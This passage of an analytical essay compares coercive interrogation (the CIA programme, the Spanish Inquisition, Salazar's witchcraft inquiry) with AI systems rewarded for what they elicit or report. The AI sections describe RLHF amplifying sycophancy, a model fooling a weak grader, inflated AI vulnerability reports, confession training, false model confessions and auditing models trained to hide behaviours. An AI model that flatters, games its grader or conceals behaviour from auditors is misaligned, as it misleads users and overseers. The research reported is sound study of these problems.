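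Mohammed also revealed the "Second Wave", a plan for further attacks after September 11, only after he learned that the authorities had arrested one of his recruits. The interrogators had stopped using the techniques days earlier, so the committee did not credit the techniques with the discovery. Long replied that they "cast a long shadow", because Mohammed could still fear that they would resume if his questioners caught him lying. That is possible, but if we credit coercion with everything a prisoner says afterwards, his later answers can never count against it. Separating the effect of coercion from that of learning about the arrest would require similar prisoners who faced the same evidence without having been coerced.

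Long used the French army in Algiers in the 1950s as an example of torture combined with good background knowledge. The army had the police's secret file on criminals and people who sympathised with the insurgents. Even a historian critical of the army's methods acknowledged "impressive results in less than three months". But the campaign involved much more than interrogation, and Long's source for how much the torture contributed was one of the officers who organised it.

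Long did not think coercion was dependable, and he accepted that the CIA had used it fruitlessly when the agency's background knowledge was poor or wrong. He also conceded that it might have been unnecessary with Mohammed, but argued that an unnecessary method can still be effective. He was right, but the CIA had justified the techniques to policymakers as necessary.

### What is unknowable

In 2011 American forces killed Osama bin Laden at a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, which the CIA had found by tracing his courier, Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA had obtained much of the critical intelligence on al-Kuwaiti before its detention programme and independently of it. The CIA replied that this intelligence had not been enough to distinguish al-Kuwaiti from many other associates of bin Laden until prisoners put it in context. Both accounts could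 be true, because an agency can have a name on file for years before anyone realises why it matters.

The CIA's director, John Brennan, wrote that it was "unknowable" whether the agency could have obtained the prisoners' information by other means. The agency also conceded that its earlier statements that it could not have done so were sincere but "inherently speculative". Officers who saw prisoners on their arrival had believed that milder approaches would fail or take too long. But the CIA usually started coercion almost immediately, so those officers rarely had a chance to test this belief.

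Brennan was right about any single prisoner, because the same man can't be questioned for the first time both with and without coercion. The problem is less hopeless for a group of prisoners. *Torturing Without a Parachute* (Schiemann and Pérez-Sales, 2018) disputes a law professor's claim that it is impossible to prove scientifically that torture does not work. If the CIA had begun every interrogation with several weeks of ordinary questioning, it would at least have known how much information this produced and how many prisoners gave nothing.

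Critics of the programme face the same uncertainty. The committee wrote in a draft that at least seven prisoners had undergone the techniques so soon after arrival that it was "impossible to determine" what non-coercive questioning would have obtained from them. Chambliss and colleagues objected that the committee was using unknowable facts as evidence that coercion did not work, and the committee later changed the passage. The objection was fair, but the uncertainty weakens the CIA's original case more, because the agency had told the government, without evidence, that it could not get the information any other way.

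### Criticism of the Senate inquiry

The most common complaint about the committee's investigation is that its staff interviewed nobody from the CIA. In August 2009, five months after the inquiry began, the attorney general reopened a criminal investigation into the treatment of some prisoners. CIA employees who talked to the committee might have put themselves in legal danger, and the agency would not compel them to appear. The committee's Republicans soon stopped participating actively because they expected the important witnesses to refuse interviews.

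The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, replied that this obstacle had lasted until the research was complete and the report was nearly finished. Instead, the staff had used the inspector general's interviews with CIA officials, the agency's oral history programme and earlier testimony to the committee.

Greer (2020), in *Examining the Shortcomings of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 'Torture Report'*, disputed that interviews had been impossible. Brian Greer, a CIA lawyer from 2010 to 2018 who had no part in the interrogation programme, pointed out that the CIA could not have stopped former employees from talking, and that some had already written books. By his account, the criminal investigation had largely ended in June 2011, 18 months before the committee approved its report. A congressional inquiry into the 2012 attack on Americans in Benghazi, Libya, conducted dozens of interviews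 while two criminal investigations were under way.

Greer was probably right that the committee could have interviewed somebody. The lack of interviews weakens some of its findings more than others. A dated cable is better evidence of whether a fact was new than an officer's memory ten years later. But interviews would have helped to show why analysts valued a report that looks redundant in hindsight, and whether an official who overstated a success believed what he was saying. The lack of interviews may also have spared the CIA some criticism, since officers who had kept their concerns out of the written record might have voiced them in person.

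Chambliss and colleagues also complained that the staff had initially asked for the emails of only 64 people, although hundreds had worked on the programme over eight years, and that the committee had not let the intelligence agencies check the draft for errors before it voted. After the CIA sent its reply, its officials and the committee's staff met for nearly 60 hours. According to the Republicans, the majority's staff spent much of that time defending their method. Feinstein said the staff had used the meetings to understand the CIA's comments and had made changes where appropriate.

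Greer mainly objected that the committee had overstated its case by accusing the agency of lying about every success. He thought this would have required a conspiracy among a great many officers, and he noted that the investigators had found no record of one in more than six million pages. David Cole, a human rights advocate and strong critic of the CIA, compared the report with the agency's reply and also concluded that the committee had treated the CIA unfairly on this point.

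But an agency can overstate its successes without a conspiracy if its officers believe in the programme, choose examples that seem to support it and leave out the other sources that contributed. Greer thought the committee would have been more convincing if it had said that the CIA sometimes exaggerated, failed to keep checking its claims and might have obtained some of the intelligence in other ways. The CIA's own reply supports at least these points.

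The CIA's reply also has limits as evidence. The agency chose reviewers who had not been responsible for decisions about the programme, but they were still CIA staff judging the CIA's truthfulness. They concentrated on the 20 conclusions and the 20 examples and did not check the whole report. According to Feinstein, they could also draw on the recollections of officials involved in the programme, whom the committee had not interviewed.

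### Whether it was worth the cost

The CIA argued that the committee had overlooked how greatly its prisoners' combined information had improved its understanding of al-Qaida, about which it had known little in September 2001. This may well be true, but that information includes what prisoners said without coercion, and lists of successes do not account for the false leads.

Kirshner thought that even a complete account of true and false leads would be too narrow, because a government should judge a method by whether it advances the political aims it was meant to serve. He imagined that the United States had won the Vietnam War in 1967 with three small nuclear weapons. He thought this would have been a disaster in the wider contest with the Soviet Union, even if it had saved American lives. The political scientist Robert Pape, writing in the same forum, judged that the strategic harm of torture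 easily outweighed its very limited benefits. Joshua Rovner, the fourth contributor, thought the long-term effects were uncertain.

Coercion also led to a loss of intelligence. A foreign partner, whose name the CIA redacted, decided not to share information that could lead the United States to detain suspected terrorists. The contents of that information are unknown. The CIA admitted that it had lost some information this way, but said that overall counterterrorism cooperation had grown substantially since 2001 and that its political analysts had found no evidence of strained relations.

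### What the Inquisition's archives show

The political scientist Ron Hassner (2022) thought too little was known about modern torture to judge whether it works, because governments hide their records. The Spanish Inquisition, a church court that pursued secret Jews, Muslims and Protestants, recorded what torturers and prisoners said. In *Anatomy of Torture*, Hassner studied its trials in Ciudad Real from 1484 to 1515, Toledo from 1575 to 1610 and Mexico City from 1589 to 1601.

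The best figures come from a manuscript of 1,046 cases in Toledo. *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020) describes it in a summary of an earlier article by Hassner. The court tortured 123 of the suspects (about 12 percent), and 29 percent of those, or about 36 people, confessed. Each confession matched what the court already knew closely enough to lead to a conviction.

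The inquisitors gathered evidence first, sometimes for years. They did not tell a suspect the charges, and when they tortured him they usually told him only to tell the truth, without asking specific questions. This made it hard for a prisoner to make up a story that matched what they wanted to hear. Under torture in Mexico City in 1596, Pedro Rodríguez Saz described a secret Jewish fast. He named the house where it took place and six other people who had been there, and was unsure about a seventh. The court could compare details like these with what other witnesses had said.

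Hassner made the same comparison across many trials and found that people under torture and witnesses who had not been tortured often gave matching accounts of people, places and events. He concluded that torture can produce true information that a prisoner would not otherwise have revealed, but slowly and in fragments at best. He also found that the information was not new to the court, which used it to confirm suspicions rather than to find new leads. The inquisitors were wary of it.

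Hassner's work is strong evidence that some statements made under torture were true. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it, because no archive records which of the 123 suspects were innocent. About 87 of them did not confess. If they were guilty, torture failed on most of the people the court tortured, and if they were innocent, the court tortured many people who had nothing to tell. Hassner also did not claim that torture works better than other methods. He considered it impossible to know, because nobody has compared them in an experiment.

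The matching accounts may also share a source of error, since witnesses the court never tortured could still have been frightened prisoners repeating what their neighbours believed. Before Hassner's book appeared, the historian François Soyer (2017) wrote that testimony under the Inquisition's torture was highly unreliable and that victims often invented it to please the torturers. He also noted that historians now question much of the evidence against supposed secret Jews. An eighteenth-century Portuguese nobleman complained that the Inquisition was a "factory" for turning genuine Christians into Jews.

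Some safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. According to the History News Network, a prisoner had to repeat a confession in full two or three days after the torture, and the court could order torture only once. But inquisitors got around the limit by "suspending" a session so they could resume it later. A prisoner who knew the torture could resume had good reason to repeat a false confession.

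### Why the Inquisition is a poor model for emergencies

Emergencies lack the conditions that made the Inquisition's results more reliable. The inquisitors could wait for years, already had other evidence and were not looking for new leads. An official trying to stop an attack wants new information within hours and may have nothing to check it against. Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020) quotes the summary of Hassner's article, in which he warned against expecting reliable intelligence from quick, improvised torture.

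Some answers given under torture are easy to check, which could support its use in emergencies. If a prisoner says that a bomb is in a certain building, the police can go and look. But searching the wrong building wastes the little time they have, and in Baliga and Ely's economic model, a known deadline makes it easier for the prisoner to hold out. The Inquisition's records contain no evidence that torture would produce the right address in time.

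Hassner thought American torture mostly failed because the CIA was hasty, whereas the Inquisition had been patient. He also wrote that the CIA chose people to torture because of what they had done rather than what they knew. That does not fit the agency's records well, since headquarters repeatedly pressed for coercion because it thought a prisoner was withholding something. Hassner urged extreme caution in applying the Inquisition's experience to modern interrogators, whose aims and society are very different.

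He advised opponents of torture to focus on its immorality, because Americans tend to find the argument that it doesn't work unpersuasive. A reviewer of the book on the website Everything Is Horrible accepted the findings but rejected this advice. The reviewer thought that politicians seldom listen to arguments from first principles, and that a leader who believes torture can stop an attack will probably use it. The reviewer therefore argued that opponents should keep pointing out that the best available evidence is against the case for torture in emergencies.

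### Alonso de Salazar's test of the witchcraft confessions

The Inquisition also investigated thousands of confessions that were almost certainly false. In December 1608 a young woman who had been caught up in a witch-hunt in France returned to Zugarramurdi, a village on the Spanish side of the border, and accused a neighbour of witchcraft. Panic spread through the Basque country. In November 1610 the Inquisition's court at Logroño sentenced 31 people as witches and burned 11 of them, five in effigy because they had already died.

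Henningsen (2020), in *Los documentos de Alonso de Salazar Frías*, used the Inquisition's papers to reconstruct what followed. Alonso de Salazar Frías, the most junior of the three inquisitors at Logroño, had voted against condemning the main suspect to death because he thought the evidence was too weak. He had voted instead to question her under torture, so he was not opposed to coercion. In May 1611 he began an eight-month journey through the region, offering pardon to witches who confessed. He dealt with 1,802 people, of whom 1,384 were girls under 12 or boys under 14.

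Many of the confessions came from threats and promises rather than formal torture. A sixteen-year-old boy told a Jesuit that children who had been hungry were saying whatever their questioners wanted because they now got plenty to eat and drink. María Martín de Legarra, a servant, confessed in 1609 and named 66 people she claimed to have seen at a witches' gathering. In 1611 she told Salazar that her employer, a parish priest, had threatened her and rehearsed her confession with her.

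Priests had described the witches' gatherings in sermons, so people who had never attended one knew what to say. Salazar's colleagues took the similarity of the confessions as a sign that they were true, but Salazar looked for details that the sermons had not supplied. He questioned 36 people from nine supposed gatherings one at a time, and asked each to point out where they had met and where the Devil had sat. In almost every case their answers were completely different.

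This was a good test because people who had really been at a gathering should usually have agreed on where it was. The nine gatherings had an average of four witnesses each. If four people who had never been to a gathering each picked one of ten likely spots at random, they would all pick the same one only once in a thousand times.

Salazar also tested 22 pots of ointments, powders and supposed poisons that people had handed over as evidence. He had physicians and apothecaries inspect them, and he tried the contents on animals and on one of the accused. All were harmless. The supposed witches then admitted that they had faked them to support their confessions and satisfy their persecutors. So even a physical object that a suspect produced was not independent corroboration until somebody had tested it.

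About 80 people withdrew their confessions. Salazar thought many more would have done so if they had been sure of escaping punishment. He had to turn away some who wanted to retract before his superiors allowed retractions in June 1611. He concluded that none of the 1,802 cases contained proof of a single act of witchcraft. He also noticed that witches appeared wherever people began to talk about them, and recommended silence as the remedy.

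In a later report Salazar criticised his own court, including himself. The inquisitors had promised prisoners their freedom if they confessed, and had left the promises out of the record. They had also left out contradictions and absurdities, such as one man's claim that he had seen all three inquisitors at a witches' gathering. Nobody recorded that a jailer had overheard one prisoner tell another that she would never get out unless she confessed, even if the confession was a lie.

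Salazar's two colleagues spent a year and a half preparing a reply. They argued that because witchcraft was secret, the court should demand less proof of it, and suggested that the Devil had blinded him. Salazar answered that the evidence was doubtful even by the lower standard, since nobody knew anything about events that were supposed to be common knowledge.

The Inquisition's ruling council sided with Salazar. On 29 August 1614 it issued 32 instructions telling the court to treat witchcraft cases with the greatest scepticism, and these included 14 of his 20 proposed articles almost word for word. The council did not go as far as he wanted. It kept witchcraft on the list of offences that people had to report every year, and did not take up his proposal to try the parish priest of Vera and two other local officials for abusing their positions. Henningsen credited the instructions with ending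 the burning of witches in Spain about a century earlier than in the rest of Europe, although local secular courts, which the Inquisition struggled to control, burned some in the following years.

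## AI systems rewarded for what they elicit or report

Alonso de Salazar spent eight months traveling to check whether the confessions of accused witches agreed with one another. An AI developer can ask a thousand fresh copies of a language model the same question in an afternoon and compare the answers. But the developer also trains the model by rewarding some of its answers so that it produces more like them. If graders reward answers that merely look true, or reports that nobody has checked, training can make false answers and reports more common.

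### The AI as collector or source

Some AI systems collect information, as interrogators do, and their developers judge them by what they find, such as flaws in a program or the hidden aims of another AI model. Such a system can raise its score by lowering its standards for what it reports or by asking leading questions.

Other AI systems are in the position of the person being interrogated. Training rewards a chatbot for its answers to questions, and so favours answers that the questioner will accept, much as pressure on prisoners did.

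| Setting | Collector | Source | What raises the AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on approval | A human rater, or a model that imitates one | The model in training | An answer the rater likes |
| Searching software for flaws | An AI agent | A program's code | A reported flaw |
| Auditing a model | Another AI model | The model under audit | A correct guess about what it is hiding |
| Training a model to confess | A grader | The model in training | An admission the grader finds accurate |

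Code can't make up a story to please whoever examines it, so an AI agent that reports too many flaws in a program is more like the analysts at Abu Ghraib, whose commanders wanted unfinished notes, than like an interrogator whose methods make his source less reliable. An AI auditor that questions another model can both report too many flaws and make the model's answers less reliable.

### Answers trained on approval

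Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. First, people judge several answers to the same question. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements for answers that nobody has rated. Finally, they adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI model.

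Raters often judge an answer just by reading it. If they slightly prefer flattery to accuracy, training can turn the slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that raters who see a flattering false answer next to a blunt true one choose the flattering one 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A standard reward model represents this preference as a gap between the two scores, equal to the logarithm of the odds. Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for drifting away from how it answered before. The best it can then do is to change the odds of giving the flattering answer rather than the true one to

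odds after training = odds before training × (raters' odds)ᵏ

The weaker the penalty for drifting, the larger *k* is. If the chatbot gave the flattering answer 10 percent of the time before training, the results are:

| *k* | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 20 | 99.7% |

The raters still prefer the true answer 40 percent of the time in every row. The calculation resembles Bayes' rule, except that it multiplies by the same weak preference *k* times, as if an analyst had counted one prisoner's statement *k* times. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the table shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preferences in the raters' data lead to this kind of drift. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

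Experiments have found that approval can rise while answers get worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, evaluators gave more than 80 percent of its answers the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. In the Marketplace test, four kinds of misleading language became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. All four also increased in a test of political neutrality, by about 4 to 10 percent. These figures measure how misleading the answers were, which isn't quite the same as how many were false.

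OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model on scores from a weaker model that it could fool. The trained model's answers became more accurate according to the weak grader but less accurate according to a stronger one. The researchers deliberately chose a grader with exploitable weaknesses, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

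The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an example from a product, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. In one reply, the model called a user's claim to be God "something very big".

Part of the problem is that a rater who scores an answer on the spot has to guess whether it will turn out to be useful, just as Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's questioners had to judge the Montana story on the day he told it. *RLHS* (2025) found that models trained on immediate feedback learned to exploit it. Models trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next were more useful and received higher ratings later.

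### AI reports of software flaws

Some of the best figures for false reports come from curl, a free program for moving data over the internet. Its maintainers receive reports of suspected vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). In July 2025, curl's lead developer estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that about 20 percent of that year's reports were "AI slop", and that only about 5 percent of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

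At the time, curl paid rewards for vulnerabilities. Since 2019 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine ones, an average of about $1,100 each. False reports earned nothing, so curl was not paying by volume, but they also cost their senders very little. Someone who could produce reports with AI for $5 each would break even if about one in 220 earned the average reward.

The curl project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that rewards gave people too strong an incentive "to find and make up" problems. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, even though AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports.

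The end of the payments may have helped, but the models had also become much better. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of vulnerabilities in a test called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Because the two changes overlapped, we can't tell from curl's experience how much each contributed.

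Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scans free software at the request of its maintainers. On 5 November 2026 it sent the curl project 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) published the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

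Of the 45 reports, 5 (11 percent) described vulnerabilities and 36 (80 percent) described ordinary bugs, so 91 percent identified something wrong with the code. Earlier in 2026, about 43 percent of reports to curl had described ordinary bugs. Stenberg concluded that the 45 were of high quality but "way too eager" to call a problem a vulnerability. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

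An AI system can also exaggerate how serious a flaw is. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave to the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. An inflated rating moves a report up the queue, so a busy maintainer may read it before one that matters more.

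### What the count of fixes can prove

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in important software, and it keeps a public ledger of those its models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries as of 2 November, using an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck.

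| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

The 4,866 unfixed reports are not necessarily false. The ledger lists a report as fixed only after somebody has read it, confirmed the flaw and written a repair. At curl, 11 of the 41 real problems still had no repair about two weeks after they were reported. A duplicate may also describe a real flaw that someone else reported first. The ledger may undercount repairs too. In September, Garrity noted that it listed 202 findings as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 as patched. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later reported 629 confirmed patches.

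Anthropic estimated precision at 94.2 percent, based on the findings that outside reviewers had examined, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The reviewers had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and found 6,009 valid. Overall precision could therefore range from 16 percent, if none of the unreviewed candidates were valid, to 99 percent, if all were. A random sample of 6,376 would have given a very close estimate, but if reviewers started with the most serious or convincing candidates, the estimate would be too high.

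Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of reviewed candidates rose by 1,368, but the number of valid ones rose by 1,433. New reviews alone can't explain that, so someone must have reversed at least 65 earlier verdicts or changed the counting method.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the withdrawn and duplicate entries cast doubt on Anthropic's 94.2 percent figure. curl's results come close to that figure, at 91 percent, if "valid" means that the code has the problem described, but fall far below it, at 11 percent, if maintainers must agree that the problem is a vulnerability.

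Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and found that some of the criticism was correct and some rested on a misreading. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with Anthropic's model and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models, so both have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers.

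### What the maintainers did about the load

By October 2026, Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic described its human reviewers as the bottleneck. It sent almost 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all of them, checked or not. It also started the scanning service that curl later joined, in which maintainers check the findings themselves.

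Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, described curl's maintainers as close to the limit of what they could handle, even though false reports were no longer the main problem. Many reports involved strange combinations of options that no real user was likely to try. Such a report can be true and still take more work to deal with than it is worth. Precision doesn't measure this because it counts a trivial flaw as much as a dangerous one.

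On 26 October, curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90 percent of the reports in recent years would have qualified. This spreads the work among more people, though Stenberg acknowledged that it also gives attackers a little more time to exploit a known flaw. The project's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations.

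Maintainers may soon have less time to handle each vulnerability report. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

A different arrangement worked much better for curl. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits engineers at the company Aisle with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or individual had ever found in curl. They also used AI to search the code, but skilled people were responsible for the findings. Aisle's employees, the collectors in this case, also wrote dozens of changes to the code, work that would otherwise have fallen to the consumers, curl's maintainers.

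### Training a model to confess

An AI system's account of its own conduct resembles a prisoner's statement more than a report about code does. In the study with the weak grader, OpenAI also trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to report when it had broken its instructions or taken shortcuts. After the model answers a question, it is asked in a further message for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about.

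A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and that score does not affect the reward for the original answer. If the model cheats on a task and admits it, it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets another for the admission. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in.

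Mohammed faced nearly the opposite incentive, because admitting that he had made something up brought more pressure. His interrogators also could not credibly promise that an admission would not be held against him. Developers training a model can keep such a promise, since the two scores are separate by design. But if they later used confessions to decide which answers to penalise, they would restore the incentive to hide things.

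In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. From OpenAI's wording, this appears to be a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. In that case, the model would have failed to confess about 9 percent of its violations if it broke an instruction in half of its answers, and 44 percent if it did so in a tenth of them. According to OpenAI, almost all the failures to confess happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise its mistake.

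The weak grader also scored the model's confessions in that experiment. As the model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly 100 percent of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that will satisfy a grader. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi also found it hard to invent a story, but his questioners rewarded him for doing so.

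The result is encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI called it a proof of concept. The likelihood ratio of a confession also depends on how often the model confesses after proper answers. If a model confessed after every violation and after half of its proper answers, the ratio would be only 2.

### Models that admit to things they did not do

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) measured false confessions directly. They asked three models 40 questions about each of four kinds of misconduct that none of the models had been trained to commit.

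| Conduct | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up academic citations | 20% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Dodging requests that could harm animals | 20% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Praising the work of a developer's staff uncritically | 20% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Promoting itself over other models | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

Some of the admissions may have been true by accident. Ordinary language models sometimes make up citations, for example, without special training. But such accidents can't easily explain why Llama admitted to all four at almost the same rate.

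Cooney and colleagues also questioned an ordinary version of Llama and a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the errors of reward models. For 11 of the questions, the honest answer was yes for the trained model and no for the ordinary one. The trained model said yes to three of them, and the ordinary model said yes to four. The innocent model therefore confessed slightly more often, as Ian Stewart thought innocent terrorism suspects might. A difference of one answer between two models means little, but a "yes" from either was clearly poor evidence.

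The answers also depended on wording. The ordinary model said it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". The trained model falsely denied having learned to exploit reward models and falsely admitted to a secret plan to take over the world.

Another set of 11 questions concerned whether models deliberately performed badly on tests. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, made false admissions on six of them. Google's Gemma 3 27B and two OpenAI models made none. Language models therefore do not inevitably confess falsely. An auditor can estimate how prone a model is to false confession by adding control questions about things the model is known not to do. Cooney and colleagues did this with models that secretly assumed the user's sex, by also asking whether they knew the user's age or hair colour.

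Researchers have also built lie detectors for models, which could offer a check that doesn't depend on what a model says about itself. The study tested four, three of which used signals such as the model's internal activity. When the researchers simply told models to lie, these three had a typical accuracy of 81 to 85 percent, counting lies and honest answers equally, so that guessing would score 50 percent. On models trained to hide something, they scored only 50 to 65 percent. The fourth detector used another model to read the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. It scored 82 percent on the models trained to hide something, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding.

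The answer keys used to judge whether a model is lying can also be wrong. In one widely used dataset, a model is labelled as lying if it answers a question correctly in a harmless setting but incorrectly when the question is made to seem dangerous. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key. It disagreed with 34 percent of the key's answers in the examples labelled as lies and 13 percent in those labelled as honest. The checking model also made mistakes, but people who reviewed a sample of the underlying questions found a similarly high error rate. A model could therefore be labelled a liar for giving the right answer when the key is wrong, just as CIA analysts judged a prisoner deceptive when his answers conflicted with their mistaken beliefs about what he should know.

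### AI auditors with ten guesses

Companies increasingly use AI agents to question other models about hidden or unwanted behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on 56 models in *AuditBench*. They had trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then not to admit it. After questioning a model, the agent listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

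With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. With the best additional tool, it succeeded 58 percent of the time.

This scoring does little to measure false findings, because it does not penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The share of correct guesses in ordinary conversation could be anywhere from 3.6 percent, if each successful list contained one correct guess, to 35.5 percent, if every guess on a successful list described the real behaviour in different words. A generous rule is reasonable for comparing tools, which is what the benchmark was designed to do, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to accuse a particular model of something.

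All 56 models also had a planted behaviour to hide, so the results can't show how often an auditor would accuse an ordinary model. Adding models with no planted behaviour would make it possible to measure that rate, and would be much easier than finding prisoners known to be innocent.

One of the tools resembles a leading question. The auditor writes the opening words of the other model's answer, and the model continues from there. This barely changed the auditor's success rate when it wrote the openings itself, but success rose to 51.6 percent when a helper model produced many varied openings. Leading a model can therefore bring out behaviour it really has, but an admission is not independent evidence if the auditor wrote its opening words.

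### Judging work that has no answer key

Developers can check an auditor's guesses against a behaviour they planted. They have no such check for many other kinds of work, including much AI safety research. To train models for such work, they may have to reward whatever a grader likes.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models grade proposals for safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and experienced researchers score them. Four researchers first judged each group of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt confident about and whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

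In 60 percent of the pairs, the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would do so in 77 percent. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50 percent that they might have been guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

The human judgements are a weak ground truth. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 percent, barely above chance. Discussion and a focus on confident judgements raised it to 68 percent, and dropping the close calls raised it further. The test therefore covers the cases on which experts agree most easily, and they could still agree on something false. A commenter on a LessWrong summary of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that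 the models had been given too little chance to think.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69 percent right. If those 74 were part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues found signs that in such pairs the models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question. If so, their errors are biased in one direction. Asking the same grader again wouldn't remove that bias, and training a model to score well with the grader would push its proposals in the same direction.

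### How well the comparison holds

The case for calling coercive interrogation proxy optimization needed five premises. Each applies differently to the AI systems.

| Premise | Approval training | Flaw reports | Confessions and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation wants true information | Yes, but also answers that people enjoy | Yes | Yes |
| It rewards the amount obtained | It rewards approval directly | Bounties paid for genuine flaws only | AuditBench credits one right guess in ten; confession training rewards accuracy |
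| The collector or trainer can push the score up | Yes | Yes, by scanning more or accepting weaker findings | Yes |
| Pushing makes the results less reliable | Yes, in several experiments | Unclear; reports became more accurate between 2025 and 2026 | Confessions became more accurate |
| Errors cost the collector or source little | Yes, if raters don't notice them | Often, because maintainers do the checking | Yes in AuditBench, but not if the confession grader notices |

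Approval training is the closest match. The link between the score and the reward is much clearer in training than it was at the CIA or Abu Ghraib, where incentives were informal and historians have to infer them. A program calculates a number and adjusts the model to increase it.

Reports of software flaws resemble coerced confessions less closely. Searching code harder doesn't change what the code contains, whereas pressing a prisoner harder can produce false claims, and careful checking at Aisle produced many reports that were both new and true. The similarity is that the mistakes fall on someone other than the party making the reports. A company can announce tens of thousands of possible flaws and leave volunteers to find out which ones matter.

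Confession training is mostly a counterexample. It also rewards a model for its answers under questioning, but in OpenAI's experiment those answers became more reliable. A questioner can therefore reward admissions without getting worse information, at least when honest admissions are easier to produce than convincing false ones and have no bad consequences for the source. Coercive interrogators often met neither condition.

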